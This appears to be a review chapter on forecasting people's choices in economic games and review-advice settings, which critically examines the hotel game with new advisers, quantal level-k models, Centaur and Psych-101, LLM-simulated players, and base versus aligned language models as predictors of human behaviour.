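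Another of their experiments shows more clearly how data from other people helps. They kept the same 100 test players, with the same six to seven training trials each, and gradually added other people to the training data. Predictions for the 100 players steadily improved, although the model had no new trials from them. In all of these tests, the training data included some of each test player's own trials. For a new player, the model would have to use typical values of the two numbers until it had data on some of that player's choices.

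The personal numbers also differed, on average, between people with low and high scores for a tendency to approach rewards, which other researchers had estimated from a separate gambling task. This hints that something about a person carries over from one task to another, but groups with different averages can still overlap almost completely.

### Predicting a person from her choices elsewhere

Altman, Bercovici-Boden and Tennenholtz (2006), in *Learning in One-Shot Strategic Form Games*, predicted a person's choice in a game she had not yet played from her choices in other games. They looked for association rules, such as "people who share in game A tend to choose right in game B". Suppose 60 of 100 people choose left in game B, but of the 40 who shared in game A, 30 choose right. Predicting "left" for everyone is correct for 60 people, while predicting "right" for the sharers and "left"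 for the rest is correct for 80.

According to a later account of the results in *Predicting Strategic Behavior from Free Text* (Ben-Porat, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020), the constant baseline of predicting the most popular action in each game outperformed leading cognitive models and machine-learning methods that rely on large data sets. Only the association rules did better than the baseline. Altman and colleagues also showed that a player who knew the predictions could use them to earn more.

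The method requires other people to have already played the target game, which is new to the person being predicted. The researcher must also be able to recognise the same person across games. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* left the method out of its comparison because of these two requirements.

Ben-Porat and colleagues predicted people's choices from a personal story instead of from their earlier choices. People wrote about a meaningful experience before they knew which games they would play, and online workers rated the writers' personalities from the texts. A program then grouped writers with similar ratings and predicted their choices in three games. Its predictions compared favourably with predicting the most popular action, though Ben-Porat and colleagues say larger experiments are needed to test whether the gain is significant.

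*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious recent attempt. In the study, 601 people recruited online each did six of twelve tasks, three from each of two categories. The four categories were *bandit* (learning which options pay), *tradeoff* (risk or delay), *structure* (categories, estimates and similarity) and *social* (sharing money). The model is built on Centaur, a language model trained on human choices from many psychology experiments. Given descriptions of two tasks and a record of what a person did in one, it predicts that person's choices in the other. It also receives the person's earlier choices in the task it is predicting, so the record from the first task helps only if it adds information beyond those choices. Asano and colleagues trained the model on data from about 80% of the people and tested it on the rest.

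Cross-Centaur beat Centaur in all four categories, but it had trained on these twelve tasks and Centaur had not, so its advantage may have come only from that training. To test whether a participant's own record improved the predictions, Asano and colleagues replaced it with someone else's or left it out. The table gives Cross-Centaur's log loss in each case.

| Predicted task | Record from same category: her own | Someone else's | None | Record from another category: her own | Someone else's | None |
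|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.776 | 0.804 | 0.822 | 0.754 | 0.756 | 0.745 |
| Tradeoff | 0.802 | 0.877 | 0.913 | 0.656 | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| Structure | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.785 |
| Social | 1.094 | 1.130 | 1.129 | 1.120 | 1.125 | 1.138 |

When both tasks came from the same category, the model predicted better with the person's own record than with someone else's in every row. The largest gain was in the tradeoff tasks, where the probability the model typically gave to the actual choice rose from 42% to 45%. How much risk a person takes in one gamble gives some indication of how much she will take in another.

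When the record came from another category, the gain almost disappeared. The tradeoff figure went from 0.658 to 0.656, and the structure figure did not change. In the bandit tasks, the model did slightly better with no record than with the person's own. In the structure and social tasks a record did help, but someone else's was almost as good, so most of that help had little to do with the individual. These figures give very little support to Asano and colleagues' claim that the gains from a person's own record extend to transfers between categories. With about 120 people in the test, differences of 0.002 to 0.005 could easily be due to chance.

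Asano and colleagues also removed whole tasks from training. Cross-Centaur still beat Centaur on nine of the twelve tasks, mostly by small margins, and did worse on the other three.

In a task with one safe and one risky option, each person's shortfall from the best possible choices correlated at 0.84 with the shortfall the model predicted, but the predicted shortfalls varied less than the actual ones. This is often true of good forecasts of individuals. In the worked example at the start of the section, the true acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 14 points, while the partial-pooling estimates have one of 10. The narrower spread is right for forecasting individuals, but a population simulated from the predictions would have too few unusual people.

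### Whether fitted parameters are stable

A simpler way to apply what we know about a person to a new game would be to reuse her fitted parameters. This works only if a parameter such as the learning rate reflects the person and not the task. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) had 291 people aged 8 to 30 do three learning tasks in one session. In one, they learned which flower each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was sometimes misleading. In another, they looked for gold coins in one of two boxes, and the correct box changed without warning. The third task had reliable feedback but up to five pictures to remember at once.

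The average learning rates for good outcomes in the three tasks were 0.22, 0.77 and 0.07. They differ partly because it makes sense to give recent outcomes more weight when the correct box keeps changing. They also differ because the model for the third task includes working memory, which leaves less for the learning rate to explain.

Differences in average learning rates between tasks would not matter much if the same people had the highest rates in every task. Eckstein and colleagues therefore also checked whether people kept their relative positions across tasks. How randomly a person chose in one task partly predicted how randomly they chose in another, though less well than the method's precision would have allowed. Learning rates were not consistent in this way, and sometimes rose with age in one task and fell in another.

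Even in the same task, people's parameters are only moderately stable from one occasion to the next. The usual measure is test–retest reliability, which is 1 if people keep the same relative positions and 0 if their results on the first occasion don't help predict those on the second. In a four-armed bandit task, *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* found reliabilities of about 0.6 for learning rates but close to zero for the rate of random lapses. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* tested people twice, six weeks apart, on three bandit tasks and found reliabilities between 0.11 and 0.51 for its measures of how they explored. In a game-like task that people played many times, *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* found reliabilities of 0.53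 for learning from losses and 0.23 for learning from wins.

Some of this instability is measurement error, because a short session gives only a rough estimate of each parameter. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* reports an average reliability of 0.43 when it compared separate estimates from two sessions, and 0.64 when one model covered both sessions and allowed for the error. Three of the four parameters in one of its tasks stayed at zero either way. If two sessions correlate at *r*, knowing the first value reduces the typical error in predicting the second by a fraction

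1 − √(1 − r²)

That is 10% for a correlation of 0.43 and 23% for 0.64. A forecaster with only one short session from a person has to use the lower figure.

People also change with practice. In a task where they learned when to act and when to hold back, *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* found that average sensitivity to rewards and punishments nearly tripled between the first session and one three days later, then levelled off. Meanwhile, the learning rate for rewards fell. The changes partly offset each other, because the immediate effect of a reward on the next choice depends on sensitivity multiplied by the learning rate. Unstable parameters therefore don't always mean unstable behaviour, since different combinations of parameters can produce the same choices.

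For a new game, it makes sense to start from that game's average and carry over only how many standard deviations the person was from the average in the earlier game, multiplied by the correlation between the two games. Someone with a learning rate of 0.88 in the task with the changing boxes was one standard deviation above that task's average. If the correlation were 0.5, her estimated learning rate in the butterfly task would be about 0.27. But since learning rates showed no consistency between the tasks, the better forecast is the butterfly task's average of 0.22, the same as for everyone else.

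## Predicting responses to new advisers and new games

A booking platform has records of how customers respond to its current sellers, but it may want to predict how they will respond to a seller who joined today. If the new seller picks reviews differently, customers will see combinations of reviews and outcomes that are rare or missing in the records. In a new game, the actions and payoffs differ too.

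### Learning the adviser instead of the person

Suppose the training data come from two advisers. The honest adviser sends a glowing review for every good hotel and a harsh one for every bad hotel. The greedy adviser sends a glowing review for every hotel. After some experience, people accept 95% of the hotels that the honest adviser praises and 65% of those that the greedy adviser praises.

A model can predict this difference by checking whether a glowing review misled the person earlier in the session, which is probably what people react to. But it can do equally well by checking whether the adviser has sent a harsh review, since only the honest adviser does that. Once a session has included a bad hotel, both rules give the same prediction, so we can't tell from the training data which one is right.

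Suppose a new adviser picks reviews at random. He sends a harsh review of one hotel and a glowing review of another that turns out to be bad. People then have a reason to be wary of his praise, but a model that uses harsh reviews to identify the honest adviser still predicts 95% acceptance. Testing the model on new people with the same two advisers would not reveal this mistake.

### The new-adviser test

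Shapira and colleagues used the app version of the hotel game to test predictions for new advisers. They defined 1,179 simple adviser programs, each of which asks at most two yes-or-no questions and then sends the best review, the worst one or the one closest to the average. The possible questions are:

- Is the current hotel good?
- Did the person accept the previous hotel?
- Was the previous hotel good?
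- Has she earned more points than the number of hotels she has accepted?

The training data has six adviser programs and the test data has six others, chosen so that the two sets tend to send reviews with different scores. The honest and greedy advisers are in the training set. One of the test advisers sends the best review if the person accepted the previous hotel and an average one if she declined it.

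| | Training group | Test group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 210 | 35 |
| Choices (87,204 in all) | 71,579 | 15,625 |
| Median sessions per person | 34.5 | 55 |
| Period | Downloaded the app by November 2022 | Played from December 2022 |

The models receive the earlier trials of a session, so they can adapt to a new adviser as the session goes on. Shapira and colleagues held back two of the six training advisers to choose their networks' settings, so the test advisers did not affect that choice.

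To measure how much new advisers reduce accuracy, they trained an LSTM on 34 people at a time. It was 81.8% accurate when those people had faced the test advisers and 80.2% when they had faced the training advisers. Some of this small gap may come from the amount of data. People who faced the test advisers played longer, so 34 of them supplied about 15,200 choices, compared with about 11,600 from 34 people in the training group. Training on all 210 people in the training group raised accuracy to 82.6%, so having six times as many people more than made up for the different advisers.

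### A simulated decision maker

Shapira and colleagues then added artificial players to the training data. Each one meets six advisers drawn at random from all 1,179 programs and repeats the ten-trial session with each adviser, using new hotels, until it scores at least nine points. On every trial, it picks one of these heuristics at random:

- *Trustful*: accept if the review's score roughly matched the hotel's quality in each of the last few trials.
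- *Language-based*: ask a language model to estimate the score from the review's text, and accept if the estimate is at least 8.
- *Random*: accept or decline by chance.

Each heuristic starts with a probability of one third. After every trial, the simulation multiplies each probability by 1 − γ, where γ is a new random number between −0.001 and 0.01. The probability that the three heuristics lose goes to a fourth option, the *oracle*, which always makes the correct choice. After *t* trials, the average chance of using the oracle is about

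1 − 0.9955ᵗ

or 4% after ten trials and 36% after 100. The paper's descriptions differ on whether the probabilities return to one third each time a player repeats a session with the same adviser. If they do, the artificial players barely improve at all.

The variety of advisers should help with the problem in the two-adviser example. Some of the 1,179 programs send harsh reviews of good hotels or mix harsh reviews with misleading praise, so a harsh review no longer identifies an honest adviser. About one in 200 artificial pairings involves one of the six test advisers, but the responses in those pairings are simulated.

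The table shows accuracy before and after adding the artificial players. Shapira and colleagues trained each network 15 times from different random starting points and called a trial "hard" for that network if the 15 copies did not all make the same prediction. For XGBoost, a trial was hard if the predicted probability was between 40% and 60%. Mamba, a newer type of network, reads trials in order, unlike the fully connected network.

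| Model | All test trials | Trials hard for the version trained on people only | Trials hard for the version with artificial players |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82.6% → 83.6% | 53.7% → 60.8% | 53.8% → 58.1% |
| Transformer | 82.3% → 83.4% | 56.5% → 61.3% | 53.7% → 58.4% |
| Mamba | 82.6% → 83.7% | 56.2% → 61.8% | 52.3% → 55.9% |
| Fully connected network | 80.9% → 82.5% | 54.9% → 61.6% | 50.4% → 56.8% |
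| XGBoost | 81.8% → 82.9% | 49.9% → 57.2% | 51.0% → 57.3% |

The LSTM's gain of 7.1 points on hard trials is the paper's headline result, but the choice of trials exaggerates it. If copies of a network disagree about a trial, some of them must be wrong, so the set consists of trials on which that network does badly. Almost any other reasonable predictor will score higher on them. On the LSTM's hard trials, predicting the majority response to each review without using any history was 56.1% accurate, 2.4 points better than the LSTM.

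The last column reverses this advantage by using the trials that were hard for the improved version. The LSTM's gain falls to 4.3 points, and the other models improve too. If we instead compare each version on its own hard trials, the LSTM goes from 53.7% to 58.1% and Mamba from 56.2% to 55.9%, but then the two versions are tested on different trials. The LSTM's copies disagreed on 15% of the test trials without the artificial players and on 24% with them.

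Artificial players were a poor substitute for people. An LSTM trained only on artificial players reached 78.6% accuracy, slightly above the 77.4% of the majority prediction. Adding artificial players to training data from people who had faced the test advisers also raised the LSTM's accuracy, from 81.8% to 82.4%, so some of their benefit may be unrelated to new advisers.

Shapira and colleagues found that artificial players who did not improve over time no longer raised accuracy, and concluded that learning from experience is an essential part of the simulation. But removing the improvement also changes the mix of sessions. Players who never improve can reach nine points only by luck, so they repeat many more sessions with difficult advisers, up to a limit of 100 each.

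Artificial players can be useful without closely resembling people. The full simulation produced better training data than the language-based heuristic with the oracle, even though it matched people less well. Its acceptance rates after different recent histories correlated at 0.65 with people's, compared with 0.79 for the heuristic. Shapira and colleagues suggest that random choices make the trained model more robust, but random choices alone provided only 11% of the full simulation's benefit.

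### How far the result extends

The reported confidence interval for the LSTM's accuracy is 0.1 points either way, but it covers only the variation between retrained copies, not how much the result would change with other people or advisers. If the gain from the simulation varied between people with a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin of error for 35 people would be about one point, as large as the gain. Six test advisers are also a small sample of the ways a seller could behave.

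Shapira and colleagues kept only the people who reached the target score with all six advisers. The test therefore provides little evidence about people who gave up, perhaps because they found an adviser too confusing or stopped paying attention. At least half of the players in the two groups were students who received course credit for finishing.

This selection also weakens the evidence that people improve. Shapira and colleagues counted sessions backwards from the one in which a person reached the target, and found that people chose correctly more often as that session approached. Part of this increase would appear even if nobody learned. Someone who is right on 70% of trials and needs eight points averages 61% in the sessions she fails and 85% in the one she passes. People who need many sessions also tend to be weaker players, and the earliest sessions in this count include only them.

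The same 1,068 hotels appear in the training and test data. Shapira and colleagues argue that this is realistic, since a platform's hotels change slowly. But it lets a model learn which reviews people like and use that to predict their responses to a new adviser. An adviser with new hotels would be a harder test.

Finally, the two groups played in different months, and the students who played in December may have differed from those who played earlier. We therefore can't attribute the whole gap between the groups to the advisers. Randomly assigning people to one of the two sets of advisers in the same period would solve this. The test could also hold back some hotels and include everyone who started.

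### New matrix games

Researchers have tested predictions for new games most thoroughly with *matrix games*, in which two people choose at the same time and a table gives the payoffs. These games have no adviser and, in the studies below, no feedback between rounds, so the model can't learn from a history. In this example, the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Column player picks C | Column player picks D |
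|---|---|---|
| Row player picks A | 10, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row player picks B | 4, 1 | 5, 2 |

The column player always does better with D, so the Nash equilibrium is B and D. In *level-k* models, people reason only a few steps. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent. *Quantal level-k* adds logit choice at each step. With a sensitivity of 1, a level-1 row player picks A 62% of the time, because A has a slightly higher average payoff against a random opponent. A level-1 column player picks D 73% of the time. A level-2 row player anticipates this and picks A only 11% of the time. If half the row players are level-1 and half are level-2, the model predicts that 37% will pick A, whereas none would in the Nash equilibrium.

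In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown compared five behavioural models on 13,863 choices in 142 games from ten earlier studies. They put all choices from a game in either the training set or the test set, although the same person could appear in both through different games. Quantal level-k predicted best on the pooled data. Nash equilibrium did worse, even when the researchers used the test data to pick the best-fitting equilibrium. In 82% of the games, every equilibrium assigned zero probability to at least one action that a participant chose.

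Quantal level-k has five parameters, and some of their fitted values made little sense as descriptions of reasoning. Wright and Leyton-Brown found a two-parameter model that predicted play in new games better. Earlier work had recommended assuming that people reason 1.5 steps ahead on average, but they estimated the figure from the pooled data at between 0.51 and 0.59.

Zhu and colleagues used many more games, randomly generated by a program with payoffs from 1 to 50. A level-1 model with logit choice and risk aversion reached 82% on the completeness scale, where their neural network counts as 100%. Letting the model's parameters depend on the game closed most of the remaining gap. The most important change was letting the randomness of people's choices vary between games. The researchers turned this into an index of a game's complexity and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new people.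 As the index predicted, payoff differences influenced people's choices less in more complex games. The index also correlated with people's doubts about their choices, but only at 0.24.

In *ElementaryNet*, D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) tested how flexible a neural network needs to be to predict people's choices in games. Their network first reduces the two payoffs in each cell of the table to one number, such as their sum or difference, so it cannot both predict the opponent's move and choose the best response to it. On 366 games from 12 studies, the network alone predicted worse than a model with two parameters. When the researchers added one explicit step of strategic reasoning, it did about as well as GameNet, a more flexible network that had been the best available. Adding more steps made the predictions worse, perhaps because of overfitting. The scores depended so heavily on which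 games were in the test set that the researchers repeated the whole procedure 250 times.

All three studies predict how often a group picks each action, not what a particular person will do. They also draw the test games from the same collection or generator as the training games, so a model trained on nine tenths of the games will usually have been trained on something similar to each new one.

### Do simple models travel better?

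Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested models on data sets that they had no part in shaping. Each data set came from a different group of people, who put cash values on lotteries with two possible prizes. The researchers trained a model on some groups, tested it on another, and calculated

normalised transfer error = error on the new group / lowest error after fitting to that group

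The denominator is the lowest error any of the methods achieves when the researchers fit it directly to the new group's data. A score of 1 means that training on other data did not increase the error, and a score of 2 means that it doubled the error.

When the training and test data came from the same group, flexible algorithms slightly outperformed economic models in most groups. On new groups, the economic models were more reliable. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, could do as well as prospect theory, but its largest errors were much bigger. The 5th percentile of the normalised error was 1.02 for both, while the 95th was 6.42 for the forest and 2.62 for prospect theory.

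New lotteries seem to have hurt the forest's predictions more than new people did. When Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had valued the same lotteries, the methods transferred about equally well. A forest's prediction is an average of answers in its training data, so if nobody there valued a lottery above $20, it can't predict a value of $60 for a lottery with a $100 prize. Prospect theory has a formula that applies to prizes of any size, although the formula may be wrong.

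Liang reports one other case in which structured models did better in a new setting, which involved recommendations about conditional cash payments, and says researchers need more evidence to know how general the advantage is. This result is relevant to new advisers because they present people with unfamiliar sequences of reviews and outcomes. A model of trust could use its formula to extrapolate to these sequences. The artificial players of Shapira and colleagues offer another solution by giving a flexible model examples of such sequences before the test.

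### Centaur and training on many experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to make a flexible model predict well in new settings by training it on a much wider range of tasks. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text to create Psych-101, a data set of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Their model, Centaur, is based on Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number and trained only these to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the person had seen and done so far.

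Centaur's average log loss on the held-out 10% of people was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each task. This means Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of 64%, while Llama gave it 56% and the psychologists' models gave it 57%.

These people took part in experiments that were in the training data. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on new experiments, including these three. The last column shows the log loss of giving every option the same probability.

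| Test | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Psychological model | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning which of two magic carpets leads to rewards | The story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Choosing repeatedly among three options with unknown payoffs | The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logic questions from a law-school admission test | The type of task | 1.65 | 1.92 | none | 1.61 with five answers |

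The carpet and three-option tasks are close to Centaur's training data. Psych-101 includes the carpet task with spaceships instead of carpets, and many tasks with two options or more than three. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, a 2026 critique, uses the psychological model as its benchmark because the carpet task has no objectively correct answers to serve as a benchmark for human performance.

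The logic questions are the strongest of the three tests, and Centaur clearly beat Llama on them. But if the questions had the admission test's usual five answers, Centaur did slightly worse than it would have by giving each answer a probability of 20%. Beating Llama is therefore not enough to show that Centaur's probabilities are useful. Centaur could still have ranked the answers better than chance, because log loss penalizes overconfidence.

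*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Centaur against Llama on nine studies in which people read computer code and answered questions about it. Centaur's log loss was lower overall (1.63 versus 1.85) and significantly lower in seven studies, but most of the differences were small. Centaur did slightly worse in one study, on code patterns that often confuse readers. Nearly half of the responses came from a single study of how easy people found code to read.

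Some of Centaur's advantage over Llama came from learning the answer format. When Lehmen and colleagues removed the code, the instructions and the earlier answers, Centaur's lead grew sharply. They suggest that it had learned to assign more probability to single-character answers, which were common in its training data. Comparing Centaur with predictions based only on the overall frequency of each answer would show how much it adds beyond learning the format.

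### Does Centaur use the task?

Some critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. Bowers and colleagues make a related criticism in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, though they consider Psych-101 a valuable resource. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that they also found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Forecasting doesn't require a theory of the mind, but such failures suggest that Centaur may be unreliable outside the kinds of choices it was trained to predict.

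Musslick (2025) distinguishes predicting a person's next choice from simulating a participant, and argues that Centaur isn't yet reliable enough for simulation. When Centaur predicts a choice, it receives the person's real choices up to that point, but in a simulation it has to continue from its own, so errors can build up. Binz and colleagues ran such simulations in three tasks, and in one of them Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people 52.8. By Musslick's stricter standard, a simulator should reproduce known effects across many tasks and also work in experiments that nobody has run yet.

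The most relevant criticism for prediction in new games comes from Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, which argues that much of Centaur's accuracy may come from patterns in people's earlier choices. For example, a model could do well by ignoring the payoffs and predicting that people will repeat their past choices. Such a model would fail in a new game where the payoffs give people a reason to switch.

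Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this idea on eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. They removed parts of the text from 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over equal probabilities remained:

| What the model received | Share of the advantage that remained |
|---|---|
| The full text | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
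| The layout and the choices, with vague words in place of what people saw and the outcomes | −12% |
| Mainly the earlier choices | −26% |

Removing the instructions did little harm, as other critics had found with Centaur. But without the details of the options and outcomes, the models predicted choices less well than equal probabilities did, so they must have used this information. Oh and Gobet confirmed that earlier choices were enough in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average.

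This is good evidence against a pure shortcut, but it doesn't measure how predictable people are from their earlier choices. The models had never trained on text with the details removed, so they may have failed partly because that text was unfamiliar. A model trained only on earlier choices would probably predict better than equal probabilities in any task where people tend to repeat their choices. Comparing that model with one trained on the full text would show how much the details improve predictions.

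### Smaller models on unseen experiments

Oh and Gobet trained 14 models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. Model size hardly affected how well they predicted new people in the old experiments. The log loss of the eight models they compared most closely ranged from 0.509 to 0.537, and their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur scored 0.524. More data on the same experiments would also add little, because the last two times they doubled the training data, the largest model's log loss fell by only 0.009 and 0.008.

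They then tested the models on 18 experiments that were not in the training data, taken from a larger collection called Psych-201. The same eight models' scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, so they typically gave the actual choice a probability of between 45% and 36%. The larger models did clearly better. Comparing the models only on new people would have missed most of this difference.

In the old experiments, all 14 models trained on human choices beat the best model without such training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. In the new experiments, only three did. The comparison puts the smaller models at a disadvantage, since Qwen3 is as large as the largest of the 14. Still, training a small model on millions of human choices may be less useful for a new game than starting with a larger language model. Nobody has published scores for psychological models on these 18 experiments, so we don't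 know whether a simple theory would have predicted them better.

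## Language models as substitutes for human data and as predictors

Language models can also be useful without training on experiments, because the text they learned from contains much about how people behave. Researchers have used them to generate training data for a smaller model by playing the decision maker in thousands of sessions. They have also used them to predict a real person's next choice directly and to simulate people, for example to test an adviser before customers use it.

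### What each use requires

A language model can predict people's choices well but simulate people poorly, or the reverse. Suppose everyone accepts every hotel with probability 0.7. A model that always answers "accept" is right 70% of the time, the highest accuracy any predictor can achieve, but it simulates people poorly because it never declines. A model that accepts at random 70% of the time simulates people perfectly, but its choices match a real person's on only 58% of trials.

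A researcher can judge simulated training data by training the same prediction model once on simulated choices and once on human choices, then testing both versions on new people. For this purpose, the simulated players don't have to resemble people in every respect. For direct prediction, the usual scores and baselines apply. Simulating whole sessions requires the most evidence, because the simulated sessions should show the same patterns and variety as people's sessions.

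### Simulated players in the hotel game

Shapira and colleagues gave five language models nearly the same instructions as the users of the hotel app and had them play against the same six programmed advisers. They then trained an LSTM on the simulated choices and tested it on 100 real people. They repeated this with 50 random selections from the 210 people in their data. They used only each person's first two sessions with an adviser, because people responded faster in later sessions and may have paid less attention. The accuracies are therefore not comparable with those from the new-adviser test, which included later sessions.

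The table shows the LSTM's accuracy by the source and number of simulated players. In the last row, the players judge only the text of the current review.

| Source of the training data | 64 players | 512 players | 1,024 players | 4,096 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 72B | 77.1% | 78.2% | 78.6% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 76.1% | 77.2% | 77.3% | none |
| Chat-Bison | 73.7% | 75.3% | 75.8% | 76.0% |
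| Llama-3 70B | 75.8% | 75.4% | 75.7% | none |
| Llama-3 8B | 72.0% | 71.4% | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Text only | 76.4% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 76.6% |

Training on 512 players simulated by Qwen-2 gave higher accuracy than training on 110 real people, but training on 256 did not. The accuracy with 110 people must therefore lie between 77.7% and 78.2%, so even 4,096 simulated players improved on it by only about one percentage point. That gain may still be worthwhile, since simulated players are much cheaper than people.

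Of the five language models, only Qwen-2 produced better training data than the 110 people, and three produced worse training data than the text-only players. More data did not help either Llama model. A researcher without human data could not have known to use Qwen-2. So this method can reduce the amount of human data needed for training, but choosing and testing the generator still requires human data.

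Simulation could be most useful for a seller who has just joined a platform, because a language model can play against the new seller's strategy before any customer does. This experiment doesn't test that use, because all the simulated players met the same advisers as the people in the test.

### Personas and the role of history

Copies of one language model with identical instructions tend to respond alike, so each extra copy adds little information. To make the players more varied, Shapira and colleagues began each player's instructions with one of eight *personas*, such as "Behave like an optimistic person." The others were pessimistic or cared about price, facilities, the room, location, staff or cleanliness. With personas, Chat-Bison needed fewer players to reach a given accuracy, and the reduction grew as the target accuracy rose. The researchers did not repeat this comparison with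 the other models. The personas are not estimates of how real people differ. Six of them are based on topics in the hotel reviews, although players earn no points for those aspects of a hotel.

The finding that simulated players are more useful if they respond to history as people do depends on how one measures the resemblance. Shapira and colleagues sorted all choices by what the player had done in the previous two trials and how it had turned out. This gives 21 situations: 16 after two or more trials, four after one trial, and one at the start. They then used cosine similarity to compare the acceptance rates of people and language models across these situations. This measure ignores how often players accept overall. If people accept 80% of hotels in one situation and 40% in another, a model that accepts 40% and 20% gets a perfect score. A model can therefore score well if its acceptance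 rate varies across situations as people's does, for example by falling after misleading praise, even if it accepts far too rarely.

A second experiment used the buying game from *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, in which sellers write their own messages over 20 rounds. Models trained on 1,024 games between language models predicted human buyers better than models trained on 72 games with human buyers, provided the models received at least four rounds of history. But the human sample was very small, and its buyers accepted nearly 12 times as often as they declined, so the 72 games contain only about 110 refusals.

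### More accurate but overconfident

Shapira and colleagues found that training on simulated players led to worse calibration than training on people, whichever language model had produced the data. They suggest that the simulated choices contain regularities that human behaviour lacks. For example, if real people accept 75% of hotels after a certain kind of review and simulated players accept 95%, a network trained on the simulated players will still predict "accept", the more common choice, so its accuracy doesn't suffer. But its log loss on real people will be 0.79, compared with 0.56 for a forecast of 75% and 0.69 for a coin flip.

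Training on a mix of the two kinds of data gave the best calibration and was more accurate than training on human data alone. A researcher could also use a small human sample to rescale the probabilities after training.

Human data were even more useful for improving the generator. Shapira and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, the worst of the five generators, by continuing its training on the 110 people's choices. Its simulated players then led to an accuracy of 80.1%, higher than any of the unmodified models achieved. Adding the 110 people's choices to the simulated data cut the average gap between predicted and observed acceptance rates from 15 percentage points to 8 without changing the accuracy.

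The same model can also predict people's choices directly. It was 74.7% accurate before fine-tuning and 79.6% after, so most of the benefit did not require simulated players. Even before fine-tuning, it was more accurate than a predictor trained on data it generated (about 72%). For comparison, always predicting "accept" would be right about 58% of the time, since people in the app accepted 1.4 hotels for every one they declined.

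### Base and aligned models as predictors

Developers first train a language model to predict text, producing a *base model*. Further training turns it into a helpful assistant, or *aligned model*. Most researchers use aligned models to predict or simulate people. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* tests whether that is a good choice, using 120 pairs of base and aligned models with publicly available weights.

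The method doesn't require the model to write an answer. The researchers give it the rules of the game and the history so far, followed by the start of a line that records the person's decision. They then read off the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. If "yes" gets 0.54, "no" gets 0.36 and all other words together get 0.10, the predicted probability of buying is

0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 60%

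If the combined probability of the decision words averages less than 0.80, these ratios are unreliable, so the researchers drop the pair of models from that game. They also drop pairs in which both models' predictions correlate below 0.3 with people's choices. In each remaining pair, the model with the higher correlation wins.

The data contain 10,050 human decisions, all made while playing against language models or against moves that a language model had produced. The table gives the number of wins for the base and aligned models.

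| Game | Human decisions | All rounds: base–aligned | First round: base–aligned | Later rounds: base–aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 1,788 | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Buying on a seller's advice | 3,180 | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
| Negotiating a price | 1,182 | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81–13 | not tested | not tested |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons. Aligned models won more often in games that people played only once, by 57 comparisons to 14, and in choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28. They also won more often in the first round of the repeated games, but only the bargaining result is clear, since the other splits, 30–23 and 39–33, could easily be due to chance.

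The result for repeated games doesn't seem to come from the format of the prompt. Base models still won about five times as often whether both models received plain text or the format designed for the aligned model. The researchers also tried different wordings, such as asking the model to predict what a person would do. Base models kept their lead in bargaining and negotiation. In the buying game, which is the closest to an advice game, no pair passed the filters with any of the alternative wordings, so we know least about the effect of wording there.

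### What the win counts leave out

The correlation filter makes the result for the buying game look stronger. The aligned model loses 32–4 with the filter and 35–17 without it. The filter removed 16 pairs for predicting badly, and the aligned model had won 13 of them. No model in the remaining pairs reached a correlation of 0.4, so the excluded models were not much worse than the included ones. At a correlation of 0.4, predictions would account for 16% of the variation in people's choices.

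The 120 pairs are also not independent, because some share a model, many come from the same developer, and all of them predict the same decisions. The reported probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ that the overall result is due to chance therefore overstates how certain the result is.

Correlation is a limited score because it doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. Suppose nine of ten buyers accept, and a model gives those nine a 40% probability of accepting and the tenth 30%. Its correlation is 1. Since both probabilities are below 50%, though, it predicts that all ten will decline. Always predicting "accept" would be right nine times, but its correlation is undefined because the prediction never changes. The base model's higher correlation therefore doesn't mean that it beats a constant baseline.

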